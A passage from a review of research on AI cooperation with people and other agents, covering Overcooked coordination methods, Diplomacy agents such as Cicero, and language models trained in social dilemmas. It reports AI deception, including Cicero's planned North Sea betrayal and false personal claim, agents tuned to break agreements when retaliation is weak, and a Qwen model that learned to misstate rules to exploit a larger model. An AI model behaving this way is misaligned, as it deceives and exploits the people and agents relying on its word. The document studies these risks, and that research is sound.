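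In a study, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than both other types in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. In some kitchens, a person and this agent outscored two people. In Coordination Ring, the agent still took the shortest path when fetching a soup, even with a person in the way, but it tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

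The advantage was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the other agents' habits. In Cramped Room, for instance, the self-play agents always took the same path to the serving counter, even when someone was in the way, and people learned to keep clear. The team's score then recovers even though the person does all the adapting, so a good score with people doesn't show that the agent can adapt.

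### Fictitious Co-Play: a crowd of frozen partners

Cloning requires recordings of people in every kitchen. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to do without them. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), trains an agent with a varied crowd of artificial partners:

1. Train 32 agents in self-play, each separately and from a different random start. Some may settle on walking clockwise and others on walking anticlockwise.
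2. Save three versions of each agent, called checkpoints: one before it has learned anything, one when it reaches half of its final reward, and one at the end. This gives 96 partners, from useless to expert.
3. Freeze all 96, so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent, the cooperator, with partners drawn at random from this set.

Freezing the partners means that only the cooperator can adapt. If the partners kept learning, they could adjust to the cooperator, and the whole group might drift into a single convention.

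Write S(π, π′, m) for the expected score when policies π and π′ play together in kitchen m. Ordinary self-play maximises S(π, π, m). FCP trains the cooperator's policy π_C to maximise its average score over the partners πᵢ:

E over i [ S(π_C, πᵢ, m) ].

The cooperator did much better when its training partners included half-trained and untrained agents as well as finished experts. When it played with a model trained to imitate human play, the pair made 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 when the cooperator had trained only with the experts. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Also giving the training partners different kinds of neural network brought no further gain.

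Strouse and colleagues had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with changing partners and kitchens. Teams with the FCP agent made the most deliveries, and people preferred it to every alternative, including an agent that had trained with a human clone. Recordings of the games suggest this was because the FCP agent spent more time moving than the others in most kitchens, so it was probably blocked less. It also used both pots almost equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

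Human data may still be useful despite this result. The rival agent's clone was trained on half of a set of only five recorded games per kitchen, and Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

Different random starts also do not guarantee different habits. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) chose partners that scored badly with one another, so that their conventions were incompatible. In a test of four agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring, only the agent trained with these partners beat people's average score with an expert human.

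### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

An FCP agent learns to play in only one kitchen. If the layout changes, even just the position of the onions, developers have to train a new set of partners and a new agent. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that an agent able to work in any kitchen might need more general, more human-like ways of coordinating, and that self-play might then be enough.

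Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested this idea. Their program can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens, all of them solvable, by moving the pots, onions, plates and serving counters. The agent trains only with copies of itself, but the kitchen keeps changing. Cross-environment cooperation (CEC) thus maximises an average over kitchens:

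E over m [ S(π_C, π_C, m) ].

The reason this helps with new partners is less obvious. In a fixed kitchen, an agent can succeed by memorising a sequence such as "go to the third square from the left and interact" and relying on its partner to do the other half of the task. That sequence fails in a new kitchen, so the agent has to look at where the pots are and what its partner is doing, a habit that is also useful with a stranger. The agent needs some memory to do this, and versions without memory failed to learn in Jha and colleagues' tests.

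Agents that had trained in one kitchen, including FCP agents, scored zero in 100 new kitchens. CEC agents also did better in cross-play in the five original kitchens, although Jha and colleagues had kept those kitchens out of the CEC agents' training. On this evidence, training in varied kitchens prepared an agent for new partners better than training with varied partners did.

The results were more mixed when eighty people played with the agents in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The CEC agent scored higher than the FCP agent but lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random and trains the agent to predict the partner's actions. Unlike CEC, E3T had trained in the kitchens used in the test. People still rated CEC above E3T, and CEC collided with them less often than any other agent did.

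Jha and colleagues also combined the two kinds of variety by using E3T's randomised partners in changing kitchens. The score in the original kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspected that the combination made learning too hard for the network and training time they used.

### Varying both

In November 2026 a group that included two of Jha's co-authors found a better way to combine them. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, call it Cross Environment Co-Play (CECP). It has two stages. First, each partner i trains in self-play across many kitchens, maximising

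E over m [ S(πᵢ, πᵢ, m) ].

The developers save early, middle and late checkpoints of six such partners. In the second stage, the cooperator trains with these partners, again across many kitchens, and maximises

E over i and m [ S(π_C, πᵢ, m) ].

These partners have each learned a sensible way to cook in many kitchens, unlike partners that act at random, although the early checkpoints still cook badly.

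The cooperator has a second task, which is to predict the next state of the game. One part of its network compresses everything it has seen so far into a list of numbers, z. Another part takes z and the cooperator's own action and predicts what the kitchen will look like one step later. Training minimises the usual reinforcement-learning loss plus 1,000 times the prediction error. (The two terms use different scales, so the large weight does not mean that prediction matters a thousand times more.)

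The next state depends on what both cooks do, but the predictor receives only the cooperator's action. To predict well, it must infer the partner's action from z. The cooperator uses the same z to choose its actions, so anything z contains about the partner can affect how the agent plays. Agents with this extra task scored higher than agents without it.

Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell from z whether the partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint, and that it became more accurate as the game went on. The same test did not work on a CEC agent's network. The cooperator also adapted its behavior to the partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring example, the top pot holds two onions and the nearer pot holds one. With a skilled partner, the agent drops its onion in the nearer pot, since the partner will probably add the last one. With a beginner, it walks to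 the top pot and completes that soup itself.

In the human study, 73 people each played six games of 200 steps, one with each of six methods, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. After each game they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether it adapted to them, got in their way or frustrated them. CECP gave the best results of the methods compared, but it is hard to say by how much because Zhang and colleagues show the human scores and ratings in charts without printing the figures. The agent's internal estimate of its partner's skill also applied loosely to people. The players it classed as late checkpoints reported the most experience with Overcooked.

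Unlike the other methods, CECP had its cooperator meet its partners in many kitchens and learn to predict them. The gain does not seem to come from greater variety among the partners. On a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, CECP's averaged 0.30 across the original kitchens, against 0.31 for FCP's and 0.43 for those of Sarkar and colleagues' method. However, the agent recognises only a broad level of skill and does not infer in detail what a particular person intends.

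### Do the gains hold up?

Experiments by a separate group, Kang and colleagues, provide a partial check. Their own method, state-blocked coordination (SBC), trains partners that lose points for entering chosen situations, such as standing in a particular part of the corridor. Each partner has to find another way to do the job, and the main agent learns to work with all of them. The table gives average cross-play scores, meaning scores with partners from other runs of the same method.

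| Kitchen | Self-play | FCP | CEC | SBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

These results again clearly show the weakness of self-play, but they don't show that varied kitchens are better than varied partners, since CEC beats FCP in only one of the four kitchens. CEC is at a disadvantage in kitchens it has not trained in, but that was also true in Jha and colleagues' comparison, where it won. CEC also had 100 times as many training steps as FCP in Kang and colleagues' tests. It is unclear why the two comparisons disagree, and their disagreement makes any ranking of the two approaches doubtful.

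Kang and colleagues also ran a study with 40 people, who played 60-second games without knowing which method they were playing with. SBC scored highest in all five kitchens, had the fewest collisions per delivery and got the best ratings for smooth coordination.

In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) made the game harder, with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders. Their agent, TALENTS, sorts recorded play into types of strategy and learns a response to each. During a game, it keeps comparing its partner's actions with what each type would do next, and it can revise its guess about the partner's type if the partner changes strategy. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports a test with 119 people in four-minute rounds. The experimenters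 slowed the agents to the pace of an average human player, so speed alone could not decide the result. TALENTS scored higher than both comparison agents, one trained with a population of partners and the other with partners from a generative model.

Several groups have found that agents do better with people after encountering varied behaviour in training. It is less certain how much each new method improves on older ones. In all of these studies, the researchers compared their own method with versions of older ones that they had usually retrained themselves, and theirs came out ahead on at least one main measure.

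An average score can also hide a complete failure with one partner. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested agents with scripted cooks that had clearly different styles of play. An FCP agent scored zero with its worst partner, and so did an agent trained with fully trained self-play partners. The FCP agent had learned to collect and serve soup but never put an onion in a pot, so it would get no soup with a partner that also left the onions alone. Teiletche and colleagues used a language model to invent partners with distinct styles and write programs for them. An agent trained with these partners averaged 31 points with its worst partner, though the score varied greatly between training runs. They did not test this agent with people.

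The number of possible conventions also grows quickly with the size of the team. In another of Kang and colleagues' tests, four agents had to reach four different goals, which they could divide among themselves in 24 ways. FCP agents scored 987 with copies of themselves but 236 in cross-play, while SBC agents scored 982 and 957. Preparing an agent for every convention it could meet may therefore be harder than it looks in the two-player kitchen.

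### Do people prefer the agents that score highest?

They often do, but ratings and scores can come apart.

| Study | People | Highest team score | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | FCP | FCP |
| Jha and colleagues | 80 | E3T | CEC, with or without extra training in the test kitchen |
| *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* | 119 | TALENTS | TALENTS over the population-trained agent, but no clear preference over the other |
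| Kang and colleagues | 40 | SBC | SBC |

Strouse and colleagues also compared preferences among their lower-ranked agents. People clearly preferred the clone-trained agent to one from a population that had learned together, even though they made about as many deliveries with each.

Collisions probably explain part of this. A person who keeps getting stuck may find the game frustrating even if the agent makes up for the lost soups by itself. The score also doesn't show who adapted to whom. But a pleasant partner can be too accommodating. Jha and colleagues think CEC sometimes lost points because it went along with people who were playing badly, while E3T may have focused more on the score.

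People's ratings on Jha and colleagues' seven questions were also closely related, which suggests that the questions mostly captured one general impression of the agent. Choosing agents by ratings alone or by score alone would be risky, since each misses a fault that the other can reveal.

### What a shared kitchen leaves out

Even in this game, a person and an agent may want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where a person who dislikes onions tries to make tomato soup. An FCP agent added onions anyway, which produced mixed soups that were worth nothing. All its training partners had pursued the same points, so it had never needed to account for other preferences. One remedy is to include partners with unusual preferences in training. Another is to train the agent to work out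 the person's goal, as in assistance games.

The human studies also involve strangers who play for a few minutes and cannot talk to each other. People who work together for months develop their own conventions, which are often useful. A test with strangers rewards an agent for adapting quickly, but does not show whether it could develop such conventions with a partner or notice when that partner's habits change.

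The biggest omission in these studies is conflict between the agent's interests and the person's. Some agents learn to step aside for people who have no way to punish them. That is encouraging, but stepping aside also increases the agent's own reward, because a blocked cook delivers less soup. If an agent could serve more soup by trapping the person in a corner and doing all the work itself, these training methods would reward it for that. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that an agent will respect its partner's preferences or welfare.

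Jha and colleagues raise the possibility that an approach similar to the one that trains agents to cooperate with strangers could also produce a machine able to harm people it has never met, in many different situations. They say that nobody has studied this well and call for research on whether it is possible and how to reduce the risk.

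## The board game Diplomacy: agents that plan and negotiate among people

In the board game Diplomacy, agents have to work with people who are also their rivals, which never happens in Overcooked. Seven players, each running one of Europe's great powers before the First World War, compete for 34 supply centres, and anyone who takes 18 wins outright. Each turn begins with private talks between pairs of players, who can promise each other whatever they like, though the rules don't require them to keep their promises. Then all seven write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them at the same time.

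A player can rarely make much progress alone. All units are equally strong, so driving one out takes an attacker and at least one supporter, which may belong to another player. Suppose England and France each have a unit next to Belgium, which a German army occupies. If one attacks and the other supports, Germany loses Belgium. If both attack, or both support, the German army stays. England and France therefore have to agree on who attacks, though each would like to take Belgium. Each also has to worry that the other will invade it instead.

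Many games end in a draw. A common scoring rule then gives a player with C centres a score of C² divided by the sum of all seven players' squared centre counts. A player with 10 centres scores 40% if the others hold 8, 6, 5, 5, 0 and 0. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh, or 14.3%.

### Self-play from scratch

Much of the research uses the no-press version, which bans messages, so players can communicate only through their moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained DORA, an agent for this version, through self-play without human data. In a two-player version, which leaves no one to ally with, DORA beat top human players, averaging 78% after a correction for luck.

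With seven players, the results were very different. The table gives the score of one agent playing against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier agent built from records of human games.

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

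SearchBot did far worse among six DORAs than DORA did among six SearchBots, so DORA is not simply a weak player. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each training run reaches its own equilibrium. If so, this is the zero-shot coordination problem again, but among rivals.

### Staying close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a remedy called piKL. It starts from a behaviour clone τ, which estimates how likely people are to make each move. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximises

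expected score − λ · D(π‖τ), where D(π‖τ) = Σₐ π(a) · ln( π(a) / τ(a) ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the agent makes each move exactly as often as people do, and it grows as the agent favours moves that people rarely make. λ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

Suppose people in some position support an ally 90% of the time and act alone 10% of the time. Supporting has an expected score of 0.20 and acting alone has 0.30. An agent that copies people gets 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.21 and has no penalty. An agent that always acts alone gets 0.30, but its divergence from human play is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. At λ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.023, so always acting alone is still better than copying people. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23, which reduces the score to 0.07 and makes copying people better.

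The best policy mixes the two moves. It makes each move with a probability proportional to τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the move's expected score:

| λ | Chance of striking out alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 45% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% |

With a high λ the agent plays much as people do, and with a low λ it chooses actions almost entirely by their score. In a real game Q(a) also depends on the other six players, so piKL recalculates everyone's policy many times and averages the results.

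In no-press Diplomacy, an agent with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, the agent scored about 5% higher than a search with no penalty and was better at predicting people. A small penalty for departing from human play therefore made the agent stronger, at least against opponents modelled on people.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built the penalty into self-play training. Their agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as a mixture of types, from those who mostly follow habit (high λ) to those who mostly pursue score (low λ). It chooses its own moves with a very low λ, so it looks for the best response to the human-like play it predicts.

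They tested it in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The ranks below cover the 43 participants, human or artificial, who played at least five games.

| Agent | How it trained | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull toward human play | 27% | 1 |
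| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learning the best response to a human clone | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

Each agent played only 50 games, and the standard errors are about 4 points for the top three. Bakhtin and colleagues accept that the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. DORA's lower score is much less likely to be due to chance. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

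Diplodocus stayed near human play but could still be unconventional. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the professional player Markus Zijlstra, who also worked on Meta's Diplomacy research, recalls playing Austria while Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre, which players often take as an act of war, and it finished in a very strong position.

### Cicero: from plans to messages

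Meta's next agent, Cicero, played the full game, including the talking. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, combined piKL with a language model trained on 12.9 million messages from about 40,000 online games. Cicero works in four steps:

1. **Predict.** A clone estimates each player's orders from the board and from that player's conversation with Cicero. piKL then shifts the estimate toward orders that would benefit the player. Cicero has no separate test for lies, but it gives less weight to a promise that the other player would gain by breaking.
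2. **Plan.** Cicero chooses its own orders as the best response to these predictions, with a small penalty for straying from what its conversations would lead people to expect.
3. **Write.** The planner gives the language model an "intent", made up of Cicero's planned orders and the orders it would like the recipient to give. It considers only orders that the recipient is likely to accept, and picks the one that is best for Cicero.
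4. **Filter.** Cicero generates candidate messages and discards the bad ones. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, and one filter removes messages that don't fit the intent. Another estimates how a message would change everyone's moves, and blocks it if it would hurt Cicero's plan, for example by warning a player of an attack.

To train the language model to follow intents, the researchers had to label millions of old messages with the orders behind them. Because players lie, the orders they went on to give were unreliable labels, so the researchers trained a model to do the labelling, using only exchanges that a lie detector had classified as truthful.

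Cicero changes its plan as the conversation goes on. In one game situation, Cicero, playing France, asked England whether they should stop fighting. In one version of the conversation, England agreed, and Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat, then pulled back its own fleet. In another, England refused and said it could not trust France, and Cicero attacked. In a third, England tried to get Cicero to abandon two important positions, and Cicero moved its fleet away but kept its armies on the coast.

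Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. The website warned users in general terms that the site took part in AI research, but Meta did not tell the players that they were facing an AI.

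### Was Cicero honest?

Meta's paper describes Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The design gives this some basis, since Cicero writes its messages from the orders it intends to give that turn. But it plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, so a promise can be sincere when Cicero makes it and out of date a minute later. The intended orders for later turns come from a model that imitates people, so a promise about next year doesn't reflect a plan. The last filter also keeps Cicero silent when the truth would help a player it plans to attack.

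Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game transcripts and called Cicero "an expert liar". In their best example, Cicero, playing France, arranged with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England its help if anyone invaded the North Sea, and reported back to Germany once England believed the promise. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero planned the attack before making the promise. They also dispute one developer's statement that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

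In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and then told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. It was probably just imitating human chat, since its planner chose only game orders. The claim was still false, and it made Cicero seem more human to someone who hadn't been told it was an AI.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as deception. Meta's developers aimed to make messages match the agent's plans, whereas Park and colleagues look at whether an agent systematically creates false beliefs in pursuit of some other goal. An agent can meet the first standard and fail the second. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also judges Cicero by what it led people to believe, and classes it as deceptive even though its developers aimed for honesty. It attributes the deception to Cicero's pursuit of a goal in a game that penalises players for revealing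 hostile plans. The North Sea case is hard to reconcile with Meta's description, but a few selected transcripts cannot show how often Cicero behaved like this.

### Did Cicero win by cooperating?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often players' attempts to persuade each other succeeded. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. The people knew they were facing an AI. They entered their planned orders before each round of talks and marked which of their own messages were lies. A program then compared the messages with everyone's final orders. It counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that had not been in the recipient's original plan.

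| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By this count, Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did. But the count is rough, because only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real, and the program could not detect a false offer of alliance, which is close to what Park and colleagues describe. People suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, but they were very poor at spotting real lies.

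People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (roughly 5%), compared with 45 of their messages to other people (roughly 2%). Wongkamjan and colleagues think people did this because they believed that Cicero doesn't hold grudges.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, although it was only about half as good as a person at persuading people. In a further 180 games, seven copies of Cicero played each other, with three able to send messages and four silent. Starting as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres. The most useful form of communication added 0.2 more than sending random messages, a difference that could easily be chance. Copies of one agent may have little need to talk, so messages may still have been useful with people. Still, both results suggest that Cicero won mainly through tactics, so its wins are weak evidence that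 it had learned to cooperate.

### Agents that break agreements, and agents that punish them

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) studied trust without using natural language. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, they gave Diplomacy agents a simple way to propose and accept agreements about the next turn. An agreement could be a general peace or an exact set of orders for both sides. When the agents had to keep their agreements, those that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as those that could not.

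Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break agreements. The more sophisticated of these "deviators" assumed that its partner would keep the deal and chose whichever orders were best for itself. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

One defence was to stop negotiating with anyone who had broken an agreement. A stronger one was to punish the offender for the rest of the game. A punishing agent chooses orders that maximise

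Vᵢ − αVⱼ,

where Vᵢ is its own chance of winning, Vⱼ is the offender's and α sets the severity of the punishment. The experiments used α = 1, so that an agent would give up one point of its own winning chances to cost the offender more than one. When most players punished in this way, the deviators won less often than the agents they were trying to cheat.

In the last experiment, Kramár and colleagues studied how an agent should cheat when all the other players punish cheating. Their deviator keeps every agreement until it would gain enough by breaking one and the other players are weak enough in their ability to retaliate. The researchers chose these two conditions by hand, then tuned the thresholds so that the agent would win as often as possible against six punishing agents. The tuned agent kept 99.7% to 99.8% of its agreements. In games where it did cheat, it waited until about turn 82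 of 101 under one set of negotiating rules and turn 93 of 110 under the other. It won 1.0% to 1.7% more often than the punishing agents.

This agent's record would look almost perfectly reliable, but only because the other players could usually retaliate. Kramár and colleagues also found that the punishing population is not quite stable. Punishing others hurts the punisher's own position, so agents that kept learning might stop doing it or start cheating too.

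### Language models since 2025

Cicero needed a purpose-built planner and a large archive of human games. Language models have since made both less necessary. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a fine-tuned language model that beats Cicero using 1.5% as much training data, though it still learns from examples that other agents produced by searching for equilibria. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets language models play the full game with no special training. The largest models did best, but small ones could also play adequately.

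An earlier version of the paper, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), reports that these models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They were better at keeping promises to defend or stay neutral, which restrict a player less. These rates can't be compared directly with Cicero's, which are shares of all messages rather than of promises. Cicero's developers had also tied its messages to its plans, a safeguard that general-purpose models don't come with. The tests covered only games played as France, with three rounds of negotiation per phase, and they provide little evidence of how the models would treat human partners.

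Researchers have also begun to train language models together in Diplomacy and study how their negotiating changes. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) hypothesizes that, as training goes on, agents more often offer a specific concession in return for a specific commitment. Such deals would make a broken promise easier to identify, but would not by themselves give an agent a reason to keep its promise.

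Good conduct may also depend on the instructions a model receives. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites earlier findings that changing the prompt, without any retraining, can turn a language model from a cooperative negotiator into an adversarial one. A model that kept its promises in one set of games could therefore behave differently if its owner told it to win by any means.

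## Language models trained in social dilemmas

Instructing a language model to win by any means affects it only while the instruction is present. Training it for its own reward can have a more lasting effect, even if the model was cooperative to begin with. Researchers first saw this in small learning programs playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the remedy they found is now being tried on language models.

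### Why independent learners end up defecting

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has cooperative equilibria, but naive learners, which treat their partner's behaviour as fixed, rarely find them. Early in training, both players act roughly at random. If a player's partner cooperates half the time regardless of what the player does, then with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the player averages 1.5 points per round by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Both players therefore shift toward constant defection and stay there, because it is also an equilibrium.

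Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, measured this over 50 training runs. In their game, each player gets −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3. The naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly what constant mutual defection would give.

### LOLA: taking the other's learning into account

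Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, was the first well-known form of opponent shaping. Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters of the two agents' policies, meaning the numbers that training adjusts, and let V¹ and V² be their expected returns. A naive agent 1 tries to increase V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA agent tries to increase its return after agent 2 has taken one more step of learning:

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η∇₂V².

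Here ∇₂V² is the direction in which agent 2 can raise its own return fastest, and η is the size of its step. For small steps, this gives agent 1 the update

change in θ¹ = α [ ∇₁V¹ + η (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V² ],

where α is agent 1's own step size. The term ∇₁V¹ is ordinary naive learning. In the added term, ∇₁∇₂V² describes how a change in agent 1's policy would alter what agent 2 learns next, and ∇₂V¹ describes how much agent 1 would gain or lose from that.

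Suppose agent 1 becomes slightly more likely to cooperate after agent 2 has cooperated. Agent 2 then gets slightly more reward for cooperating, so it learns to cooperate more often, which benefits agent 1. The added term rewards agent 1 for making the initial change. Over many repetitions, this leads to something like tit-for-tat.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for naive learners. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents in the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent each earn a point for any coin they pick up, but an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while naive agents took coins of either colour. The LOLA agents' figure fell to about 60% when each agent had to estimate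 the other's parameters from its behaviour.

When a LOLA agent played against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, it averaged −1.28 and the naive learner averaged −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners would against each other, but the LOLA agent, which was shaping the other's learning, gained more.

LOLA is impractical for language models because it uses the matrix ∇₁∇₂V², which has an entry for every pairing of one agent's parameter with the other's. For two models with 7 billion parameters each, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. LOLA also assumes that an agent knows how its co-player learns, and it accounts for only the co-player's next learning step.

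### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, achieved a similar effect with much less computation. They assume that the more a co-player expects to gain from an action, the more often it chooses that action. An agent can then influence the co-player by changing how much the co-player's actions are worth, without having to model its learning process. They also show that LOLA's extra term has the same basic form as theirs.

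The method relies on advantages. An action's advantage for a player is the difference between the return the player can expect after the action and the return it could expect beforehand. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage for the agent is positive and less likely if it is negative. For agent 1 at time t, Advantage Alignment replaces that advantage, A¹ₜ, with

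A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ.

- A²ₜ is the advantage for agent 2. It is positive if what happened at time t was good for agent 2.
- The sum adds up agent 1's own earlier advantages. The discount factor γ gives recent ones more weight.
- β sets the strength of the whole added term. At β = 0, the method is ordinary naive learning.

Take β = 1, γ = 0.9 and a single earlier round. Helping costs agent 1 something, so its own advantage is −0.5, and it is worth +1 to agent 2. If agent 1's last advantage was −2, the added term is 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 × (−2) = −1.62. The total is −2.12, and training discourages helping more strongly than naive learning would. If the last advantage was +2, the added term is +1.62 and the total is +1.12, so training reinforces helping despite its cost. The signs reverse for an action that harms agent 2:

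| Agent 1's last advantage | Weight on helping (−0.5 for agent 1, +1 for agent 2) | Weight on harming (+0.5 for agent 1, −1 for agent 2) |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1.12 | −1.12 |
| −2 | −2.12 | +2.12 |

Agent 1 learns to help when things have been going well for it and to retaliate when they haven't. It learns this without anyone having to program tit-for-tat or tell it which actions count as cooperation.

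The method requires every agent's advantages during training, although the finished agent needs only its own observations. Developers can easily obtain the advantages when all the players are programs, but to train an agent with people, they would first have to estimate how much each person gained or lost from every action.

### Three games for language models

Piche and colleagues brought both naive learning and Advantage Alignment to language models. They used three two-player games, each with ten rounds:

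- **The repeated prisoner's dilemma**, with the usual payoffs. The prompt never names the game and calls the actions A and B, so a model can't simply recall what it has read about it.
- **Split No-Comm**, in which the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 apiece to each player, and both can see all the values. They state at the same time how many of each they want. If they ask for more than there is, each gets a share in proportion to its request.
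- **Trust-and-Split**, in which they divide ten coins. Each player gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each sends one message, then both make their claims. The game reveals hands and claims after every round, so a lie comes to light.

In Trust-and-Split, the pair does best if both tell the truth and the player with the winning hand takes all the coins. That player scores 100 points and the other scores 0, but each holds the winning hand equally often, so both average 50. If both always claim every coin, they get five each, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

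Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to maximise their own rewards in self-play. All of them became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model at first scored above the greedy level and then drifted down to it. The Qwen models improved for a while in the two splitting games before they collapsed. In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins, so they would have looked good to someone who read only their messages.

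Language models trained in social dilemmas have learned to lie when lying raised their reward. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to take a growing share of the coins, sometimes by misstating the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would say that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and the other player should claim less. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. In one such game, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that its partner was lying. The same training also worked against GPT-5 nano, though in only one run.

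These results matter because the agent became deceptive without being asked to. It was rewarded only for its own points, and a company might use roughly the same reward to train an agent that buys or sells on its behalf.

### Rewarding cooperation without always cooperating

In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues tried the obvious fix of rewarding each agent for both players' total points. The resulting agents cooperated almost perfectly with each other but were defenceless against greedy ones. The table compares such unconditional cooperators with greedy agents and with Qwen agents trained by Advantage Alignment. In Split No-Comm, the greedy and always-cooperative agents are simple fixed programs. Scores are points per round, with the first-named agent's score first.

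| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Always cooperative with always cooperative | About 128 each | 49.9 each |
| Always cooperative with greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
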